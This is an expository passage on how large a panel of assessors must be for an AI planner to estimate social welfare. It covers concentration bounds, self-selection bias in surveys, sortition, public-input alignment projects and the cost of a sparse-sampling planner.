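The size of the country has almost no effect on this number. It matters mainly through 1 − n/N, the share of the population left out of the panel, which is nearly 1 for any small panel in a large country. A town of 1,000 would need a panel of about 420 and a town of 10,000 about 675, while a country of 10 million and a country of a billion would both need about 720. How much a panel's average varies by chance depends on how much people's utilities differ and how many people are drawn, and adding millions of similar people to the country changes neither.

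Greater precision requires many more people. Halving the permitted error quadruples the panel, so an error of 0.01 would take about 18,000 people. Precision matters when plans have similar expected welfare. In the village, the clinic and the road differ by 0.05, so errors of up to 0.05 in each estimate could reverse their order. Keeping both errors below 0.025 takes about 2,900 people. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about 320 people to the original 720.

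The 720 are sufficient whatever the utilities look like, but they are not a minimum. The hardest case for an average is a country with half its people at 0.01 and half at 1, and even there the usual normal approximation gives about 380. If utilities cluster, fewer will do. Bardenet and Maillard also give bounds of a type named after Sergei Bernstein, which use the variance σ² as well as the range. The simplest of them is

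$$P(\bar x-\mu\ge\varepsilon)\le\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2+\frac23(b-a)\varepsilon}\right)$$

With a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives about 170 people. The government would not know the standard deviation in advance, but Bardenet and Maillard have a version that uses an estimate from the sample.

### Other welfare functions

A power mean is an ordinary average with a step before and after it. At q = −1, for instance, one replaces each utility by its inverse, averages the inverses, and inverts the result. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore apply the inequality to the transformed utilities and then work out what an error there does to welfare. This is their Lemma 5, which holds as long as the permitted error is smaller than the society's welfare:

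$$P\big(|W_q(I_n)-W_q(I)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(1-\frac nN)(1+\frac1m)}\,\Gamma\right)$$

Here I is the whole society, I_n is the panel, and

$$\Gamma=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(1-2^q)^2\,b^{2q-2}}{(a^q-b^q)^2} & q<0\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{(b+\varepsilon)^2(\log b-\log a)^2} & q=0\\[2ex] \dfrac{q^2a^{2q}}{(b+(1-q)\varepsilon)^2(b^q-a^q)^2} & 0<q<1\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{(b-a)^2} & q=1\\[2ex] \dfrac{q^2a^{2q}}{(b+q\varepsilon)^2(b^q-a^q)^2} & q>1\end{cases}$$

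A small Γ requires a large panel. In the running example, Γ is about 1 at q = 1, 0.04 at q = 0 and 0.000026 at q = −1.

The lowest possible utility strongly affects the panel size because the transformation widens the range of answers. At q = −1, a person with utility 1 contributes 1 to the average and a person with utility 0.01 contributes 100, so the answers range over 99 units instead of 0.99. The required panel grows with the square of that range. It would be 29 million people, nearly three times the population, but correcting for the share of the population left out reduces it to 7.4 million. Raising the lowest utility from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces it further, to about 230,000. At q = 0, the transformation is a logarithm and the range is narrower, so the same change reduces the panel from about 17,000 to 4,300.

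| Welfare function | People sufficient by Lemma 5 | People sufficient by a sharper calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 720 | 720 |
| q = 0.9 | 2.6 million | 880 |
| Geometric mean (q = 0) | 17,000 | 2,600 |
| q = −1 | 7.4 million | 38,000 |
| Worst-off person | 9.5 million | 9.5 million |

These numbers also suffice in the worst case, but they can be far higher than necessary. They jump from 720 at q = 1 to 2.6 million at q = 0.9, although the two functions give similar welfare for any society. This happens because a step in the proof replaces the society's welfare with the lowest utility anyone could have, and that step can be avoided. Welfare at q = 0.9 is calculated by raising each utility to the power 0.9, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/0.9. Since utilities are no higher than 1, the last operation enlarges an error in the average by at most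 a ninth. It is therefore enough to know the average to within 0.045, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 880 people for that.

The sharper figures for q = 0 and q = −1 come from Bernstein's inequality. The average of the inverses is hard to estimate only if some people are very badly off. But the more such people there are, the lower welfare is, and the less a small error in the average changes it. Inverses between 1 and 100 with mean y have a variance of at most (100 − y)(y − 1). If we put this bound into the inequality and try every y, the hardest case is a society with a welfare of about 0.75, where 38,000 people are enough. Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider the poor results for q other than 1 hard to improve. They suggest that Bernstein's approach might help if one makes assumptions about the distribution of utilities, but in this example it helps without them.

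After the improvement, the figure still depends on the lowest utility. At q = −1, it rises to about 380,000 if the lowest utility is 0.001 instead of 0.01.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that some of this difficulty is real. The paper applies power means to the average utilities of groups rather than to the utilities of individuals. In one example, everyone in group A has a utility of 1, while each member of group B has a utility of 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. If every sampled member of B reports 0, the sample cannot show whether p is zero or just very small. When the groups are equally large, welfare measured by the geometric mean is 0 if p = 0 and 0.1 if p = 0.01, and telling these apart takes about 300 answers from B. When B is a fifth of the population, welfare reaches 0.1 at p = 0.00001, so about 300,000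 answers are needed, and this number grows without limit as B's share shrinks.

The example depends on utilities of zero, so setting a positive minimum utility removes the worst of the problem. But someone has to choose that minimum, and when q is 0 or below, the choice affects both the panel size and how much weight the worst-off get.

Cousins proposes measuring harm instead. Power means of the groups' average harm with an exponent of 1 or more give extra weight to the groups that suffer most, and they are essentially no harder to estimate than the averages. But turning utilities into harms changes the trade-offs between groups, except at the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes. A society that has chosen the geometric mean of utilities therefore cannot switch to harm and expect the same ranking of states.

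### The worst-off person

Under the worst-off rule, a small panel cannot reliably estimate welfare. Suppose everyone in a country of 10 million has a utility of 0.5 except one person, who has 0.01. Welfare is 0.01, but any panel without that person gives an estimate of 0.5, just as it would if everyone had 0.5. A random panel of n people from a population of N includes that person with probability n/N, which is 1 in 10,000 for a panel of 1,000. To be 95% confident of including that person, the government must ask 9.5 million people.

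A panel is likely to miss the single worst-off person, but it can be much smaller when others are equally badly off. If 1,000 people share the worst outcome, a panel of about 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 100,000 people share it, a panel of 300 is enough. A government that cares about the worst-off can therefore focus on something a sample can find instead of the single worst-off person, though every such substitute loses something.

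**A low percentile.** The government could rank states by the utility of the person at the 5th percentile, who is better off than 5% of the population. With about 1,800 assessors, the panel's 5th percentile will lie between the country's 4th and 6th with roughly 95% confidence. The error in utility may still be large if utility varies widely among people near that point. More seriously, a plan can ruin the 500,000 people below the 5th percentile without changing the result. Like the median, the 5th percentile violates separability.

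**The worst-off group.** The government can divide the population into groups, estimate each group's average and take the lowest. With 20 groups, asking about 1,300 people from each, or 26,000 in total, is enough to estimate all 20 averages to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The lowest average doesn't reflect inequality within a group. If the village counts Dan and Eva as one group, their average with the understaffed clinic is 0.25, although Eva is at 0.1. Using smaller groups reduces this problem, but each group still needs about 1,300 people, and when a group has fewer members than that, the government may have to ask nearly all of them.

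Mistakes are also most likely for small groups. Cousins trained a classifier to predict who earned over $50,000 in a standard income dataset, using rules that gave more and more weight to the racial groups it served worst. Results for those groups improved greatly on the training data, but the gap between training results and results on new data generally widened as the weight increased. An AI faces the same risk if it picks the plan that looks best for a small sample of a poor group.

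**Extra sampling.** The government can draw more people from groups it knows to be badly off. If it knows that the worst-off person is among a particular 100,000, asking 95,000 of them is as likely to include that person as asking 9.5 million people at random. To estimate the average as well, it must weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its size. *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) finds that where extra sampling helps most depends on the welfare function. Estimates of average welfare depend on the typical precision across groups, while estimates under the egalitarian rule depend more on the precision for disadvantaged groups. The paper develops methods that sample in stages until the estimates are good enough.

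Extra sampling depends on knowing who *will be* badly off in a predicted state, and they may not be the people who are badly off now. Eva, the village's main landowner, would not be on any list of the poor, yet she is the worst-off villager if the clinic goes ahead. So the groups may have to change from one plan to the next.

A power mean with a negative q doesn't require a list of groups, but it requires people's utilities to be comparable as ratios. With q = −1 and a panel of 38,000, it gives heavy weight to everyone near the bottom, although a single person among 10 million has almost no effect. If a government is willing to compare only levels of utility, the low percentile is the natural choice.

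### One panel, many states

So far the panel has judged one state. An AI comparing plans needs the welfare of many, and it would be wasteful to draw new people for each. If the same panel judges M states, the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. To keep the total at 5%, each state's chance must be at most 5% divided by M. Solving Hoeffding's inequality for this, with average welfare and utilities from 0 to 1, gives

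$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At an error of 0.05, the panel needs about 740 people for one state, 2,100 for a thousand and 3,500 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of states adds only about 460 people.

This holds only if nobody uses the panel's answers to choose the states. An AI that searches for states the panel likes will tend to find ones that the panel likes more than the country does, and the formula does not account for this.

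The Irish citizens' assembly of 2016–2018 had 100 randomly selected members. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 people are enough to estimate one state's average utility to within 0.14, or a thousand states' to within 0.23. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) extends the logarithmic result from the average to the whole distribution of answers. It measures how far the panel's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the population's. The panel size needed to keep this distance small for all states at once also grows with the logarithm of the number of states, and does not depend on the size of the population.

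Brustle and colleagues also study how a society should divide a budget among m projects, which allows infinitely many outcomes. If people's dissatisfaction changes smoothly with the allocation, a panel whose size is proportional to m, apart from a factor that depends on the permitted error, chooses nearly as well on average as the whole population would. They prove that no better analysis could reduce this growth with m, so a budget with ten times as many projects can need a panel about ten times as large.

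A government can afford a panel of 740 or 3,500 members, but the workload for each member is a problem because the formula assumes that every assessor judges every state. Judging a million states at a minute each would take more than eight years of full-time work. Giving different states to different panels would reduce each member's work, but with 3,500 people per state the total is still 3.5 billion answers, or 350 from every person in the country. A state could also score higher than another merely because its panel included more people who always answer too high, a problem that using a single panel avoids.

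## When a group of respondents is representative

The figure of 720 people holds only if everyone invited takes part. When the organisers of a citizens' assembly write to random households, usually only a few percent volunteer, and the volunteers may differ from the rest in ways that affect their answers.

A panel can be representative in at least three senses. It is random if chance alone decides who is on it. It is matched if its members have the same mix of ages, incomes or other listed traits as the population. It is accurate if its combined answers give the same result as everyone's answers would. An AI needs an accurate panel to compute welfare. A large enough random panel is very likely to be accurate to within a known margin, but a matched panel can be badly wrong.

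Suppose an AI predicts a state in which the government keeps everyone's medical records in one database. Half of the country's 10 million people trust the government and have a utility of 0.8 in that state. The other half distrust it and have a utility of 0.2, so the average is 0.5. Trust is equally common at every age, in both sexes and in every region. A polling firm recruits 1,000 people whose mix of age, sex and region matches the country's, but people who trust the government are three times as likely to accept. The panel therefore has 750 people who trust the government and 250 who distrust it, and its average is 0.65. The error of 0.15 is three times what the government was willing to allow, and recruiting 100,000 people in the same way would not reduce it.

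A panel's accuracy also depends on the state and the welfare function. The same 1,000 people might be an excellent panel for a new road, if trust in the government is unrelated to who would use it. For the database, the welfare estimate from their answers is too high by 0.15 under the average and by about 0.17 under the geometric mean. Under the worst-off rule the estimate is exact, because the lowest utility is 0.2 in both the panel and the country.

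### How self-selection becomes error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error when people choose whether to answer. Let R be 1 for a person who answers and 0 for one who doesn't, and let f be the share of the population that answers.

1. The respondents' average utility is the population's average of R times u, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the population's average utility leaves the covariance of R and u, divided by f.
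3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)).

The result is

$$\bar u_{\text{respondents}}-\bar u_{\text{population}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

where ρ is the correlation between answering and utility, and σ is the standard deviation of utility in the population. The formula needs no assumption about why people answer or stay silent, only that the answers are true.

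In a random panel, the correlation ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.0003 in a country of 10 million. Because ρ shrinks as the country grows, a random panel of 720 works as well for a country of a billion as for one of 10 million. When people choose for themselves whether to respond, ρ can be larger.

Suppose a million of the 10 million people volunteer, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.1, the square root is 3, and the error is 0.015σ. The average of n random respondents typically has an error of about σ/√n, which equals 0.015σ when n is about 4,400, so the million volunteers' average is about as accurate as that of 4,400 random respondents. A small difference in volunteering rates is enough to produce this correlation. If half the country likes a plan and half dislikes it, ρ is 0.005 when 10.15% of those who like it volunteer and 9.85% of those who dislike it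 do.

A pollster who treated the million as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.002σ, less than a seventh of the real error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." When the sample isn't random, accuracy also depends on the size of the country. If ρ stays at 0.005 but the million volunteers come from a country of a billion, their answers give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 40 random respondents.

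However, the same difference in people's willingness to volunteer can produce very different values of ρ. In the database example, ρ is also 0.005, but because only one person in 10,000 is on the panel, its 1,000 members are worth just four random respondents. If a million people volunteered and those who trust the government were still three times as likely to do so, ρ would be 0.17, and the million volunteers would also be worth four random respondents. So the figure of 4,400 applies to a population whose members are almost equally willing to answer.

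Meng estimated ρ for the 2016 US presidential election from a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. The correlation between answering and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate no more accurate than answers from 400 chosen at random.

He could estimate this only because the election revealed the true result. Everyone in a sample has answered, so the sample alone cannot show how answering is related to utility. No election or count reveals all 10 million utilities for a predicted state, especially if the AI then avoids that state. The government would have to estimate ρ from questions whose true answers it knows, and hope that ρ is similar for the predicted state.

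### What vaccine surveys got wrong

Whether someone has been vaccinated is such a question, because health authorities count the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many US adults had received a first COVID-19 dose with the official count, between 9 January and 19 May 2021.

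| Survey | Responses | How people came to be in it | Error by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to a random sample of Facebook users | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Emails and texts to a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | An online panel recruited by post from random addresses | Close to the count |

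About one US adult in a thousand answered the Facebook survey each week. Putting that share and the 17-point error into Meng's formula gives a correlation of only about 0.01. Even so, Bradley and colleagues found that 250,000 responses could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10. The two large surveys reported tiny margins of error, which did not reflect this inaccuracy.

The Household Pulse result is a real case like the database example. Bradley and colleagues show that the survey's weighted sample matched the adult population on education and race, but its estimate of the vaccination rate was still 14 points too high. Vaccinated people must have been more likely to answer for some reason that those traits do not capture. The much smaller Axios–Ipsos survey put more effort into reaching people, including those without internet access.

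The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* examines two surveys in India. The larger had a median of 25,000 responses and overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, while the smaller had a median of 2,700 and overestimated it by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with the official vaccination rate. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 surveys differed from the official rate by more than chance would explain, 24 of them because they were too high. Smaller surveys can be wrong too, and most of the German ones were too high, so averaging them would not have helped much.

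*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's side, argues that ρ is a poor measure of a survey's usefulness because it can rise without the sampling getting worse, and because the formula leaves out other sources of error, such as people answering wrongly. It also defends using large surveys to track trends, where a constant error in the level does little harm.

The defence partly works for an AI that compares plans. If welfare is the average, Meng's formula also applies to the difference between each person's utility under one plan and under another. The error in the comparison then depends on the correlation between answering and how much a person gains from the choice. If contented people answer more often, every state's estimate is too high, but the ranking of plans stays the same as long as contentment is unrelated to who gains. Differences in how people use a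 rating scale were harmless under the same condition. That condition is least plausible for the plans that divide a society most, because the people who would lose from them may also be the ones who refuse to take part.

### Weighting and post-stratification

Pollsters usually correct for uneven participation by giving some answers more weight than others. In post-stratification, they divide the population into cells, such as people under and over 50, average the answers within each cell, and then weight each average by the cell's share of the population. Suppose half the country is over 50, but 700 of the 1,000 panel members are over 50. If the older members rate a state 0.4 on average and the younger ones rate it 0.6, the plain average is 0.46, while post-stratification gives 0.5. This is equivalent to giving each older member's answer a weight of 0.71 and each younger member's a weight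 of 1.67.

The correction assumes that within each cell, the people who answer have the same average utility as those who don't. In the database example this is false in every cell, so weighting by age, sex and region leaves the estimate at 0.65. Weighting by trust in the government would correct the estimate, but the government would first have to know how many people nationwide trust it, and people who distrust it may not say so.

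Adding more traits makes the assumption more plausible, but soon there are too few people to fill the cells. Ten traits with three levels each make 59,049 cells, so a panel of 1,000 leaves nearly all of them empty. Pollsters can instead use raking, which adjusts the weights until the panel's weighted totals match the population's on each trait separately. This assumes that no combination of traits, such as being both young and rural, affects who answers and what they say beyond the effects of each trait alone.

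A third method is to estimate each person's chance of answering and weight their answer by the inverse, so that someone with a 2% chance counts five times as much as someone with a 10% chance. This removes the bias if the estimates are correct and nobody's chance is zero. Errors matter most when the chance is low, since estimating 1% instead of 2% doubles a person's weight. Meng concludes that weighting often reduces the error, but none of the usual methods is likely to bring the correlation down to what random sampling achieves.

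Weights also add noise, because the result depends more on fewer people. In the example with the two age groups, the 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 840 equally weighted ones. For a power mean other than the average, the government can weight the transformed utilities in the same way. Under the worst-off rule, weights don't change the result, because only the lowest answer counts and weighting can't add people who never replied. Meng notes that nobody has yet defined his measure of data quality for a population's minimum.

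### Choosing the panel by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to correct the mix of people before anyone answers. They invite random households, then draw the panel by lot from the volunteers, using quotas to match it to the population. Political theorists call selection by lot sortition.

Quotas conflict with giving every volunteer the same chance of a seat. Suppose 90 volunteers have a university degree and 10 do not, and a panel of ten needs five of each. A volunteer without a degree then has a 50% chance of a seat, while those with degrees have a 5.6% chance on average. No lottery can avoid this gap, but when there are many overlapping quotas, a poorly designed procedure can make the chances far more unequal than necessary.

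Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, solve this part of the problem with an algorithm that builds a lottery over panels that meet all the quotas. The algorithm makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In data from ten real assemblies, it gave volunteers much more equal chances than the best earlier method. Organisers had already used it for more than 40 assemblies when the paper appeared.

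This is fair to the volunteers, but most people never volunteered. In an earlier paper, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), Flanigan and co-authors try to give everyone in the population an equal chance of being selected. They estimate from people's traits how likely each is to volunteer, then favour volunteers with lower estimates in the lottery. This is a form of inverse weighting and has the same weakness. It works only if people with the same listed traits are equally likely to volunteer, whatever they think of the government.

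*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies the idea to the annotators who train chatbots. It either replaces the usual convenience pool with a panel that meets demographic quotas or weights the pool to the same effect. It warns that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values".

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) studies how good a panel's decisions are for the whole population. It places people and options in a space where distance measures how much a person dislikes an option. A panel's metric distortion is the largest possible ratio between the population's total distance to the option the panel chooses and its total distance to the best option. Suppose the options are tax rates of 20% and 40%, and three people want the lower rate while two want the higher. The total distance is 40 percentage points for the lower rate and 60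 for the higher. A panel of the two who want 40% would choose the higher rate, giving a ratio of 1.5.

They prove that a random panel can bring the ratio close to 1 on average, and that the panel's size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of options. Because an unlucky draw can still give a high ratio, they also study Fair Greedy Capture, an algorithm that forms one group of people who are close together for each seat and draws one member from each group. Everybody keeps an equal chance of a seat, and the ratio stays below a fixed constant even for the worst panel the algorithm could draw.

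These guarantees assume that the panel picks the best option for its own members and that everyone in the population would accept a seat. The total distance is a utilitarian measure, so it can be small even when a few people lose a great deal. Fair Greedy Capture also requires the distances between people. If organisers infer these from age and income, people who are similar in both will look close even if they disagree on the database question.

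### Who counts as a member of the society

These calculations take the population of 10 million as given. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) separates three decisions that the designers of an AI for a whole society must make: whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The choice between ratings and gambles is about measurement, and the choice of q is about aggregation. Standing comes before both because it determines N and who can be invited.

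Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs some answer before it can consult anyone. A referendum on standing would have the same problem, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Statistics cannot settle who has standing either, because Meng's formula does not determine whether a person missing from the list is outside the population or is a member with no chance of answering, whose absence weighting cannot correct.

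Children are the largest group that surveys of adults leave out. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million people are children, and in some state the adults have an average utility of 0.6 and the children 0.3. The country's average is then 0.54, but even a large random panel of adults will give 0.6. Older children could report their own utilities, but a parent would have to answer for an infant, and the answer may mix the child's interests with the parent's.

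If the government dams a river, farmers in the next country may lose their water. An AI that counts only residents can do these farmers serious harm and still meet the definition of alignment perfectly. Counting everyone an action affects seems fairer, but a dam affects far more foreigners than a change to income tax does. If each plan had its own population, the AI would be comparing averages over different groups of people. To avoid this, it would have to include everyone affected by at least one of the plans, and then ask foreigners about plans that make no difference to them.

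Nobody can survey people who are not yet born, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model leaves them out because it assumes a fixed population. Later years count only through the utilities of people alive now, so a plan that runs down the water supply over a century could rank first. Assessors or a language model could report on behalf of future people, but nobody could check the reports.

### What AI developers have asked the public

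AI developers face the same problem on a smaller scale whenever they use human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat annotators as a sample from a target population. What a model learns from them must generalize to a broader population of users and to prompts and responses that nobody has judged. Since 2023, several developers and research groups have sought feedback from people other than their usual annotators.

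The largest recent effort, Anthropic's Public Record, surveyed the attitudes of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, including people who do not use AI. Anthropic recruited them through the polling company YouGov, weighted their answers, and plans to repeat the survey regularly. If the respondents were a random sample, their average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 would very likely be within 0.006 of the population's average, by Hoeffding's inequality. They were not a random sample, so the survey's accuracy depends mostly on the weights.

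In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how a chatbot should behave in sensitive cases. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

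OpenAI adopted some of the changes based on the answers, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also chose the prompts, so the 80% measures agreement on those prompts rather than on the Model Spec as a whole.

The follow-up tested whether one group's views carry over to another. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) scored new responses using criteria that the first participants had rated or written, such as presenting both sides of an argument. They then asked 685 people from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries to rank those responses. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. The first group's criteria were therefore of some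 use in predicting the preferences of people outside it, although the newcomers had also agreed to take part in a study.

Earlier projects had broader samples or more direct influence on a model:

- **Community Alignment (2025).** Zhang and colleagues collected comparisons of chatbot responses from 15,000 people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes them as representative samples of five countries.
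- **PRISM (2024).** Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the research platform Prolific, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants talked with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the replies. The result is a public dataset that links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.
- **Collective Constitutional AI (2023).** Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, using the online platform Polis. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this produced 75 principles, which overlapped by about half with the list that Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's list performed equally well on standard tests and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the list it used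 for Claude 3.
- **OpenAI's consultations (2023).** The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public which AI risks mattered most, with OpenAI as the intended audience. As Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains, participants compared pairs of statements and could add their own. OpenAI also funded ten teams in 12 countries to try out other methods, as *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes.

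Such methods have had a modest effect on deployed systems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that developers have explored them without meaningfully adopting them, and that companies have little incentive to give up control of their models. A representative sample would not change that. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that public control also depends on which decisions are open to the public, at which stages people take part, and how their input affects the outcome.

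Most of these projects asked people how a chatbot should behave, and none asked for their utilities in predicted states of society. One of OpenAI's prompts, for example, is a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants judged what a good answer should do, such as cite evidence from pilot schemes. Someone who wants the chatbot to be neutral may still expect to be much better or worse off with a basic income, and the rankings don't record this.

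Two proposals would give randomly selected citizens more power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three sets of principles for models. Developers would have to adopt one of these sets to win federal contracts. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the technology should advance. Its members would have to compare the societies that faster and slower development might bring about, which is much closer to judging predicted states than choosing how models behave.

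## How many predicted states must be judged

The panel sizes so far apply once the states to be judged have been listed. An AI that plans only for next year can make this list by using its world model to sample some states for each plan. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of alignment also counts welfare in all later years, and that welfare depends on what the government does next in every state that might arise. The AI therefore also has to sample the states that could follow each sampled state, and people have to judge those too.

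### The sparse sampling planner

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, gave a method for choosing actions when there are too many states to list. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one random next state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer adapt it to a society by using the world model as the simulator and a panel of assessors as the source of rewards. From the current state, the planner works as follows:

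1. For each action, draw K predicted states from the world model, have every assessor judge them, and estimate next year's welfare with the panel formula given earlier.
2. For each action, draw C more predicted states and treat each one as a new starting point.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 from every new starting point until the tree is H levels deep. Count welfare beyond that as zero.
4. Work back from the bottom of the tree. An action's value is its estimated welfare next year plus γ times the average value of the C states drawn for it. A state's value is the value of its best action.
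5. Take the action with the highest value in the current state. Next year, start again from the state that has actually arisen.

With h levels left to plan, the calculation in step 4 is

$$\hat Q^{h}(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V^{h-1}(s_i),\qquad \hat V^{h}(s)=\max_a \hat Q^{h}(s,a)$$

where r̂ is the panel's estimate from step 1 and Q̂⁰ is zero.

The depth H can affect which action looks best. In an earlier example, one plan gives a welfare of 0.7 in the first year and 0.5 afterwards, and another gives 0.55 every year. With γ = 0.9, the steady plan is better in the long run, but a planner chooses it only with a depth of five or more.

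Greater depth also requires the panel to judge many more states. With two actions and K = C = 2, the panel judges 4 states at depth one, 20 at depth two and 84 at depth three. Each extra level multiplies the number of starting points by C times the number of actions.

### What the theorem promises

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that this planner can be probably approximately aligned. The government chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of failure δ. For any finite q, if the world model is accurate enough, some values of K, C, H and n (the number of assessors) satisfy both requirements.

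All four values depend on a number β, the error that the proof allows from each source. Let ΔU be the range of possible utilities, |A| the number of actions, and d the world model's divergence from reality, which is zero for a perfect model. Then

$$\beta=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}{8}-\frac{\sqrt d\,\Delta U}{\sqrt8\,(1-\gamma)}-\frac{(1-\gamma)\gamma^k\Delta U}{8}$$

and the theorem requires, with a slight rearrangement of the formula for K,

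$$H\ge\log_\gamma\frac{\beta}{\Delta U},\qquad K\ge\frac{\Delta U^2}{\beta^2}\left[(H-1)\ln\frac{(H-1)|A|\,\Delta U^2}{\beta^2}+\ln\frac{24k}{\delta}\right],\qquad C\ge\frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}K$$

The proof requires accurate estimates for k future decisions, and the user can choose k within limits. For average welfare in a population of N, the panel needs at least N/(1 + N/2K) people.

Now apply this to the country of 10 million with its ten plans. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1 and let the welfare function be the average. With γ = 0.9, a welfare of 1 in every year is worth 10, so long-run welfare lies between 0 and 10. Suppose the government accepts a tolerance of 1, which is like losing 0.1 of welfare every year. It wants 95% confidence and somehow has a perfect world model. With k = 100, the requirements are:

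| Quantity | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | How many years ahead the AI looks | 64 |
| K | States judged per action at each starting point | 806 million |
| C | New starting points per action | 65 billion |
| n | Assessors | 9.94 million |

The panel is 99.4% of the population, and would still be about 83% in a country of 330 million. The tree has roughly 10^744 starting points, and the panel judges about 8 billion states at each one. The total is about 10^754 states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

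A fairly generous tolerance leads to such numbers because the planner makes a choice every year, so small losses add up. To keep the long-run loss below 1, each choice may be at most 0.1 worse than the best available, because a yearly loss of 0.1 has a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The AI compares estimated values, and both can be wrong, so each may be off by only 0.05. Each value is a sum over many years, which reduces the permitted error to 0.005 in any one year. The proof divides this equally among four sources of error: the choice of panel, the K judged states, the C starting points, and the years after the tree ends. Each source gets β = 0.00125, which is 1/800 of the tolerance.

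Estimating one average to within 0.00125 with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million states. K is nearly 700 times larger because the estimates must be accurate throughout the tree at once. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, which kept it manageable for a million states, but even the logarithm is large for 10^744 starting points.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer also give a version without the failure probability δ, in which welfare averaged over the planner's own random draws is always within the tolerance. This version raises K to about 1.3 billion in this example.

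### Why independence from the number of states is not enough

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy computable if the number of simulator calls and answers it needs does not depend on how many states exist. The planner meets this standard because the AI needs only averages over next states, not the probability of each one. A random sample estimates an average equally well whether there are a thousand possible states or infinitely many. So although a society has infinitely many possible states, the tree contains a finite number of them, however finely one describes people's lives.

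But the number of states to be judged grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, which depends on the discount factor and the tolerance. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that they are not yet concerned with efficient policies and describe their own as demanding when the tolerance is small. In the example, their policy is already far from feasible at a tolerance of a tenth of the whole scale.

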